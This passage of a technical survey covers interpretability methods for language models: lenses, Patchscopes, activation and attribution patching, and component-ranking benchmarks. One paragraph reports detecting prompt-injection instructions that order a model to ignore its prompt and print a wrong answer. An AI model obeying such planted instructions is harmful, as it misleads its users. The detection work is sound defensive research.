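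The logit lens also works badly on some models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no plausible predictions from it before layer 21, even with an extended version that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. When they averaged probabilities over many texts, the lens's averages differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word can therefore rank high because the lens gives it a high probability in every text. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers for similar reasons and treats the readings as a sign of what is decodable, not as direct causal evidence.

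### What fitted lenses add

Suppose the unembedding vector of "eroded" is $(1, 0)$ and that of "closed" is $(0, 1)$, and ignore rescaling. A hidden vector of $(1, 3)$ gives logits of 1 and 3, so the logit lens ranks "closed" first. But if the remaining layers add $(4, -2)$ to every hidden vector, the final vector is $(5, 1)$ and the model predicts "eroded". The lens's top word does not match the model's prediction, even though the later layers added nothing specific to this text.

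The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns such a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ supplies what later layers usually add, which is $(4, -2)$ in the example. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for layers that store the same information in different directions. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays frozen. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

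A lens that learns to match the final output can succeed through correlation alone. If texts containing "steep" often lead to "eroded", the lens can learn to map one directly to the other, even if the model needs ten more layers to make that prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same information. They searched for the directions in the layer-18 vectors of Pythia 410M whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each direction from the model's own vectors and ran the remaining layers. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on directions the model uses, but it comes from averages over many texts, so it doesn't confirm any single reading.

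They also used the lens to detect instructions planted in a prompt, such as an order to ignore the rest of the prompt and print a wrong answer. Changes in the lens's predictions from layer to layer separated prompts with planted instructions from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual one middle-layer vector was, did equally well on those five and clearly worse on only one of the others. The readable predictions added little to detection, but they could still help a person see what the planted instruction did.

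Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fit a lens in another way. Their Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the final vectors with respect to the hidden vector:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

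The average runs over a thousand texts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Because it includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can show words that a vector would tend to make the model write further on, not just the next word. For "bank", these could include words about slopes. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the token the model was about to write. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and go straight to the output. They find the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for seeing these steps, though less reliable than their own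 lens in early layers.

Because $J_l$ is an average, it describes what a vector would do in a typical text, but attention may not use that vector in the text at hand. The readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. They cover only single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can be missing from the list.

### Patchscopes

A list of single tokens is a poor description of a sense like "sloping land beside a river". *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets whole phrases by inserting the vector into a different prompt. For "bank", we could run "The steep bank was" and save the vector at "bank" after some layer. We would then run a second prompt that describes a few things and ends in a placeholder, such as "piano: musical instrument, Oslo: capital of Norway, x". At a chosen layer, we would replace the vector at "x" with the saved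 one and let the model continue. The second prompt doesn't contain "steep", so anything in the continuation that is specific to the slope must have come through the saved vector.

The researchers used this method to follow the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna 13B. After the first two layers, the model's generated description was of a country in the United Kingdom. After layer 4 it was of a title held by female sovereigns, after layer 5 of the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and after layer 6 of Diana herself. The vector at "Wales" incorporated more distant words layer by layer in these early layers, where the logit lens gives little useful information.

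The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which one inserts the hidden vector unchanged at the last layer. One can also insert it at an earlier layer, into a prompt that repeats tokens ("a → a; b → b; x"). In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this predicted the model's next word better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens for vectors from layer 10 onwards. For vectors from the first ten layers, it did about as poorly as the logit lens.

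Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether a vector contains facts about its subject. For example, they inserted the vector for "United States" in place of x in "The largest city in x" and checked whether GPT-J wrote "New York City". They compared this method, Patchscopes, with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the vector. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive (47.8% against 5.0%), and worse on one. However, the scoring favoured Patchscopes, which was marked correct if inserting the vector at any layer of the second run produced the answer within 20 tokens, while the probe was scored on a single prediction.

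The test also can't separate information in the vector from information added by the layers after the insertion. A vector that identifies only the United States can pass, since those layers can supply the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later layers. That help could make the results misleading for an ambiguous word. If the vector at "bank" held no clear sense, the model would probably still write a fluent description of the more common one.

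### Adding up the changes between layers

The lenses so far show a separate prediction at each layer, but they don't divide the final prediction among the layers. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes to do this with integrated gradients. The target score is the probability $f(h)$ that the logit lens gives to the token the model wrote. The path starts at a baseline, an average over the sequence, and runs in straight lines through the hidden vectors at one position, from one chosen layer to the next, up to the final vector. Each layer's score is the integral over the stretch that ends at it:

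$$\text{IG}_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{j-1} + \alpha(h_j - h_{j-1})\big)\cdot(h_j - h_{j-1})\,d\alpha = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1}).$$

The second equality is the completeness of integrated gradients, applied to a single stretch. When one adds up the scores, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends of the path remain:

$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j = f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{base}}).$$

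The scores therefore satisfy completeness for the probability itself, whereas direct logit attribution divides up only the logit.

In the paper's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answers a question about Vietnam's capital with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." These are the scores for four of the answer's tokens. The last layer's score is calculated from the total.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
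|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

"Capital", which already appears in the question, is readable by layer 12, while both parts of "Hanoi" become readable only near the end. The first column spans the baseline to layer 12, so "capital" may have been readable much earlier.

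The formula also shows that the integral isn't needed. The differences between logit-lens probabilities at successive layers always add up to the total change from the baseline, even though the probabilities themselves don't add up to anything, which is Nguyen's criticism of the lens. If the lens gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 at three layers and the baseline gives 0, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which total 0.9. IG-Lens's default score, which adds up observed changes in probability instead of gradients, equals these differences for any number of steps, so subtracting ordinary logit-lens probabilities gives the same table. The scores therefore have the same bias as the logit lens, and the jump of 0.59 for "anoi" at the last layer could partly reflect a change in how the model stores the answer.

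IG-Lens also leaves out every effect that passes through later layers. Nguyen states this limit and recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total causal effect. That advice seems mistaken, because direct logit attribution has the same limit.

The paper proposes a test of whether the scores locate anything real. If a token's probability appears mainly at one layer, ablating that layer should lower the probability more than ablating other layers would. Nguyen reports no result, so the evidence so far is that the scores add up correctly, which they would in any network.

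### Splitting the unembedding into features

All senses of "bug" share one unembedding vector, so a high logit for "bug" doesn't show which sense produced it. Sparse Readout Prism splits that vector into parts. He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary, which writes the vector of each token $t$ as

$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i + r_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, the $d_i$ are feature directions that all tokens share, and $r_t$ is whatever is left over. In the main experiments each token uses at most 256 features, out of 65,536 for Qwen3.5-2B. For a decoded vector $h$, feature $i$ contributes

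$$c_i = (z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,(h \cdot d_i)$$

to the logit of token $A$ minus the logit of token $B$.

Suppose "bug" is 2 parts of an insect feature and 3 parts of a defect feature, while "insect" is 4 parts of the insect feature. In a text about software, let the vector's dot product be 1 with the insect direction and 5 with the defect direction. The insect feature then contributes $(2-4) \times 1 = -2$ and the defect feature $(3-0) \times 5 = 15$, so "bug" scores 13 higher than "insect". In a text about animals, let the two dot products be swapped. The contributions are then −10 and 3, so "insect" scores 7 higher than "bug".

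In the real example, the prompt to Qwen3.5-2B is "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features whose top tokens include "defect", "crash" and "debug", so "bug" leads because of its software sense.

Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, estimates from the features alone had a median error of 10.1% and favoured the right token in 92.6% of cases. They were much less reliable when the two logits were close. Only 23% of estimates for the smallest differences had the right sign and an error below 50%, compared with 97% for the largest. Logits may well be this close when a model gives similar weight to two readings of a text. Retraining the autoencoder also changes the features, so two versions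 can divide the same score differently.

He and colleagues then tested whether the features identify word senses in new texts. They used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of 20 ambiguous words. For each text, they decoded the last vector of a fill-in prompt and scored the ambiguous word as a candidate output. They picked the eight features that best distinguished each sense from the others in the training texts, then assigned each new text to the sense whose eight features contributed most. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every sense equally, however rare.

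| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tested | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Same, with shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Whole decoded vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

A few readable features carry most of the information about the sense, but a simple classifier using the vector itself identified the sense slightly better than the features did in all three models.

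The labels are the senses the writers intended. A high score means that the intended sense is decodable, but the test didn't check whether the model continued the text in that sense. The scored word was often far from the model's top choice, with a median rank among all tokens of 174 on Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 on the Llama model. To study errors, one would need to take texts that the model misunderstands and check whether the features point to the wrong sense.

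### Lenses fitted on different languages

He and colleagues also found that a fitted lens depends heavily on the texts used to fit it. They fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden vectors. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens decoded a layer-26 vector of Qwen3.5-9B as "London", while the Chinese-fitted lens decoded the same vector as "伦敦", the Chinese word for London.

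For 80 to 90 prompts, the next table gives the share on which two lenses had different top tokens and the share on which the same feature contributed most to both top tokens. The ranges cover four layers. The ridge lens is a linear map related to the tuned lens.

| Lenses compared | Different top token | Same main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral-3-8B, same language, different texts | 1–10% | 84–99% |
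| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese, ridge lenses | 24–94% | 11–72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Jacobian and ridge, both English | 49–92% | 9–75% |

The second row shows that a fresh sample of texts in the same language changes little, so the large disagreements must come from the language of the texts. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 made little difference on Qwen3.5-9B. Gurnee and colleagues used about a thousand texts, so their lens may be somewhat more stable, but more English text wouldn't make an English lens neutral.

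The language of decoded words can't establish which language the model is computing in, because it can change with the lens. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English lens decoded the hidden vectors into mostly words in Latin script, and the Chinese lens decoded the same vectors into mostly Chinese characters. This weakens the argument of Gurnee and colleagues, who decoded English words from the hidden vectors of a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the model was computing in English.

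Claims about concepts hold up better, though not fully. When two lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both in 60–61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. In one such case, the tokens were "London" and "伦敦", which name the same city. But most disagreements on Qwen didn't share a main feature, so they may be more than differences of translation. The same problem could affect word senses. A lens fitted on financial news might decode an unclear vector at "bank" as "loan", while one fitted on travel writing might decode it as "shore". Nobody seems to have tested this, but fitting two lenses on different texts would be a sensible check before relying on either reading.

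### Decodable information and used information

A successful readout shows that some procedure can recover a word or a sense from a vector. The later layers determine whether the model uses that information, and most readouts skip those layers. In the earlier "river bank" example, a lens would decode the same words from the vector at "river" even if the attention weight on it were zero.

A word's absence from the lens's readings is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for the past tense. When they asked for the next word, the model answered in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readings of the passage. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. The model evidently used the tense both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it.

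Gurnee et al. showed that the model uses the representations the lens reads by changing them. They asked the model to think of a sport, and just before the answer the lens gave "Soccer". They then replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden vectors with a "Rugby" component of the same size and ran the remaining layers, and the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, these swaps put the new word in the model's top five in 88% of trials. The removal test for the tuned lens also ran the model's remaining layers. He et al. removed features too, but only from the decoded vector just before the unembedding, so their test checks the arithmetic of the readout and can't show whether later layers use the features.

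## Replacing a representation and measuring the change

Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in a hidden vector was good evidence that the model used the vector, because the later layers ran on the changed vector and gave a different answer. The methods in this section measure influence by replacing a hidden vector or the output of one component, running the rest of the model, and recording how much the target score changes.

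### What to put in its place

Ablation overwrites a vector to remove its information. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and noise ablation adds random numbers to it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

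As with a zero baseline, all three remove everything the vector contains, so a drop in the score doesn't show which information mattered.

Activation patching instead inserts the value that the same vector has on a second prompt. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because the choice of second prompt controls what changes.

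The second run can also be produced by adding noise to the token embeddings of a prompt. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022, then restored the original hidden vectors to see which ones brought the answer back. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly too little the model still answers correctly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that such choices can change the conclusions and recommends swapping words instead of adding noise.

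### One patch, step by step

In this example, the clean prompt is "The steep bank was" and the corrupted prompt is "The closed bank was". The prompts have the same number of tokens, so every vector in one run has a counterpart in the other. The target score is the logit of "eroded" minus the logit of "robbed". The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Run the clean prompt and save its hidden vectors. The target score is 3.
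2. Run the corrupted prompt. The target score is −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but after layer 8 replace the vector at "bank" with the saved clean one. The later layers compute everything else as usual, and the target score is now 2.
4. Divide the change by the full difference between the two prompts:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75.$$

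Here $m$ is the target score. A normalized effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

Repeating this for every position and layer gives a map of effects, some of which follow from the architecture. The vectors at "The" are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect at any layer. Among the token embeddings, only the one for "steep" differs, so it has an effect of 1. After the final layer, the vector at "was" has an effect of 1 and the others have 0. These values are useful for checking the code, but we can learn about this particular model only from the layers in between.

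The logit difference can show an effect even when a patch restores nothing. If a patch breaks the model and makes both logits equal, the target score rises from −1 to 0, which gives an effect of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still trust the logit difference more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

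### Sufficient or necessary

The patch above put a clean vector into the corrupted run, which tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Putting the corrupted vector into the clean run tests whether the clean vector is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Suppose this reverse patch lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the effect, measured as a drop from the clean score, is $(3-2)/4 = 0.25$. The vector at "bank" is nearly enough to produce the preference for "eroded", but most of that preference remains without it, perhaps because attention at "was" can also draw on the vector at "steep".

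Heimersheim and Nanda call the sufficiency test denoising and the necessity test noising, although neither involves random noise. They stress that the two are not mirror images. Suppose parts $A$ and $B$ each equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is either $\min(A,B)$, which needs both parts, or $\max(A,B)$, which needs only one. Patching $A$ alone has these effects:

| | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
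|---|---|---|
| Clean $A$ into corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted $A$ into clean run | 1 | 0 |

The capped sum from the first section follows the pattern in the right-hand column. Either test, run alone, will miss every part of one kind.

"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than it seems. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Inserting values from random words into the clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Inserting clean values into the corrupted run shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean value already includes the effect of the head. A high effect in a late layer may therefore mean only that the vector passes on what earlier layers produced.

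Researchers can separate these cases with path patching, which sends the replaced value to only one chosen later component and the original value to all the others. This shows whether $A$ affects the output directly or only by changing $B$.

The distinction between the two tests is still standard. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing the reward models that rate a language model's answers, labels the tests the same way. It uses the necessity test by default and suggests zero ablation only when there is no contrasting text to patch from.

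### Values the model never produces

A replacement test is informative about the model's normal behaviour only if the later layers process the new value normally. They probably don't process a vector of zeros normally. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that patching only sets components to values they would actually take on some input, so it is safer.

This defence applies to each patched value but not to its combination with the unpatched values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Replacing the whole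 vector avoids this, but the vectors at the other positions still come from a different prompt. In our example, "was" would receive a riverside vector from "bank" and a vector about being closed from the position before it.

Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering a hidden vector and found that all three shifted the vectors away from their natural distribution. They argue that this is often harmless, since later layers may not respond to the unusual directions. It does harm when the unusual vector activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The patched model can then give the expected answer through a pathway that the unpatched model doesn't use.

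Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They added such pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch them off to see exactly which interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far the new vector was from natural ones didn't work as a warning sign. On prompts that call for "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that came through a hidden pathway, where 0.5 is chance.

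Their own test restricts each neuron in the layers after the replacement to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the preference disappears. The score was 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

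In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement. That test was designed to provoke the problem by searching for an effective direction while excluding the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary patching of a whole vector between two similar prompts involves no such search, and is probably much less likely to succeed by an abnormal route. But the low percentages can't rule out unusual combinations of normal neuron values, because the range check often misses those.

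### Later layers that compensate

Some attention heads have little effect on the output until another head is ablated. In one well-studied task, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, backup heads do part of the copying instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the compensation is incomplete. They cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that other components replace about 70% of the lost contribution, so the remaining 30% is usually still visible. This is a fair reply for detecting important components but not for ranking them. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference and has a backup that replaces 70% of its contribution, while another head adds 1 and has no backup. Ablating the first lowers the logit difference by only 0.6,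 and ablating the second lowers it by 1, so the test ranks the second head higher even though the first normally contributes more.

The 0.6 still correctly measures what would happen without the head. Inserting the head's clean output into a corrupted run gives the head a higher score, because either the head or its backup is enough on its own. Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal a backup that a single test would not.

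### What the prompt pair decides

Patching can only find vectors that differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country, because the model uses those equally for both prompts.

The same applies to "The steep bank was". Patching from "The closed bank was" tests for information about the sense of "bank", while patching from "The steep roof was" tests for information about the noun. A vector could have a large effect in one test and none in the other. Mueller and colleagues say that the second prompt largely defines the task.

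This dependence makes patching precise, so it seems wrong to treat it purely as a defect. But it also means that an effect found with one pair may not hold for other sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with pairs that differ in one small respect, then confirming the result with a wide range of prompts. To confirm it, researchers replace everything outside the components thought to be important and check that the behaviour survives.

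### Effects that do not add, and what it costs to measure them

In the table above, when either part is enough, replacing $A$ or $B$ alone has no effect, but replacing both has an effect of 1. When both parts are needed, replacing either one has an effect of 1. Replacing both also has an effect of 1, which is half the sum of the single effects. The effects of single patches therefore don't determine the effect of a joint patch. Liu and Chen cite a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that such interactions also distort ordinary patching estimates, and that the distortion grows with the distance between the clean and patched vectors.

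The complete remedy would be to test every combination. For the 132 hidden vectors in our example, patching every pair takes 8,646 runs, but testing all combinations takes $2^{132}$ runs, or about $5 \times 10^{39}$. At a billion runs per second, testing them all would take more than $10^{23}$ years.

Even patching components one at a time takes a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the gold-standard causal test but note that the compute it requires grows in proportion to the number of components and quickly becomes prohibitive. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and run real patches only on a short list of components.

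### Scoring a ranking of components

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method's ranking picks out components that work together. These components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them, called edges. They act across all positions of a text, so the benchmark doesn't directly test scores for a single vector such as the one at "bank".

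To score a ranking, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components at their normal computation and replaces all the others with their values from a second prompt. If $C$ is the set it keeps, the result is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when everything is replaced. This is the normalized effect from before, applied to a set of components. Mueller and colleagues call it faithfulness. They compute it for ten set sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and plot it against size.

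The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR). Higher is better, and including components that push towards the right answer raises it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a set of components that exaggerates the model's preference is penalised as much as one that understates it by the same amount.

On the "Mary and John" task, ranking edges by their exact individual effects gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it gave 0.49, while a gradient-based estimate of the same effects gave a surprisingly better 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method because it was so slow, and that the effects of single edges may predict their joint effects badly.

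*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Learning the ranking with Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues presented in September 2026, learns a ranking from joint replacements instead of testing components separately. Each component $H$ has a score $s_H$ that starts at 0. At every training step, the method draws a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, which is the number of components to keep. It then turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

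$$\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H \alpha_H = k.$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the weights add up to the budget. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29.

The method doesn't fully keep or replace any component during training. It uses a blend, called a soft replacement:

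$$h_H^* = \alpha_H\, h_H + (1-\alpha_H)\, h'_H.$$

Here $h_H$ is the component's value in the current run, and $h'_H$ is its value on the other prompt. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust the scores so that the blended run preserves the original answer. After training, the components are ranked by their scores.

A larger budget raises every component's weight without changing their order, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. Drawing a new budget at each step makes one ranking work for every size. Earlier methods of this kind learned a selection for one size at a time, and training them at many sizes took about 50 times as much computation.

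The derivative of the training loss $\ell$ with respect to a score links the method to gradient × activation:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_H} = \alpha_H(1-\alpha_H)\,(g_H - \bar g), \qquad g_H = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_H^*}\cdot(h_H - h'_H).$$

$g_H$ is gradient × activation with the other prompt as the baseline, and $\bar g$ is its weighted average over all components. At the first step, all scores are 0 and all weights are equal, so the gradient is a constant times $g_H - \bar g$. Subtracting the average is what "centred" means in the earlier result about integrated gradients. $g_H$ differs from the ordinary score only in that it comes from a run in which every component is already partly replaced.

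In later steps, the low-ranked components are closer to their replacement values than the high-ranked ones. A component then gains or loses credit according to what it does alongside those currently ranked high, which patching components separately can't measure. On the benchmark's validation set, the method averaged a CPR of 2.06 when ranking heads and feed-forward blocks. Without learning, it scored 1.33, almost the same as integrated gradients with ten steps (1.30).

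Matryoshka Attribution also did much better than real patches of single components. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, ranking by the sufficiency test scored 0.24 to 0.40, and ranking by the necessity test scored 0.42 to 1.55. Each test required 63,000 to 144,000 runs of the model per task, compared with 500 training steps for Matryoshka Attribution. The sufficiency test may have done poorly because most components need others to have an effect, so restoring one alone does almost nothing.

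### What a score of 5.6 means

Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark's official leaderboard for ranking edges, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it was ahead on every combination of model and task.

However, components that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would score only about 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that the selected edges often produced a logit difference several times larger than the full model's. This can happen when a ranking leaves out components that oppose the right answer. The result is good evidence that the method finds components that support the answer, but it doesn't show that they reproduce the model's normal computation.

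Arora and colleagues criticise the metric themselves. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. The metric also gives little weight to small sets, because all the sets of up to 1% cover less than a hundredth of the curve's width, while the step from half the model to all of it covers half. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that last step, which adds an area of $0.5 \times (0+1)/2$.

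They therefore add a measure called compactness, the share of test cases in which the selected components still favour the right answer, averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small sets count more. The table compares their method with integrated gradients. The neuron results come from additional grammar and arithmetic tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate score for each neuron at each token. Some averages are calculated from the results for individual tasks.

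| What is ranked | CPR, Matryoshka | CPR, integrated gradients | Compactness, Matryoshka | Compactness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 2.06 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Edges | 6.59 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Neurons at each token | 6.22 | 1.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The large lead in CPR disappears when the measure is compactness, and integrated gradients is clearly better on edges. Sampling small budgets more often during training raised edge compactness to about 0.92 and lowered CPR only slightly, to 6.29. That version seems better for finding a short list of components that preserves the answer.

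Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset of prompt pairs. A researcher studying why a model misread "bank" in one sentence would first have to build a set of similar pairs, whereas a single activation patch needs only that sentence and one variant of it.

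## Fast estimates of replacement effects and their errors

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. This saves little time for the 132 hidden vectors of "The steep bank was", since 132 real patches are quick to run. But Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feed-forward networks, or about 1.8 million neuron values over four tokens, and real patching would need a separate run for each value.

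### A straight line from one point

Let $a$ be the activation in the run that receives the patch, and $a + \delta$ its value on the other prompt. $M(a)$ is the target score as a function of this activation, with the rest of the run unchanged up to that point. The real effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient × activation with the other prompt's value as the baseline.

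Suppose $M(a) = a^2$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2 and the change in $a$ is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The real effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The estimate is too low because it uses a slope of 2 for the whole change, while the slope rises to 6 as $a$ reaches 3.

Taylor's theorem gives the missing part:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi.$$

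The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. In the example it is 2, so the second term is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$ and the total is 8. The remainder $\Phi$ is zero here because the third and higher derivatives of $a^2$ are zero.

The direction of the patch matters too. From 3 to 1, the slope is 6 and the estimate is −12, but the real effect is −8. Estimating the result of a sufficiency test therefore requires gradients from the corrupted run, and estimating the result of a necessity test requires gradients from the clean run.

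### A warning score and a correction

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the example, the score is $4/4 = 1$, so the omitted term is as large as the estimate. For the patch from 3 to 1, it is $4/12$, or about 0.33.

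For a vector with 4,096 dimensions, $H$ has almost 17 million entries, but the score doesn't require all of them. Differentiating the number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ directly, with a second backward pass. The corrected estimate adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the original. On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

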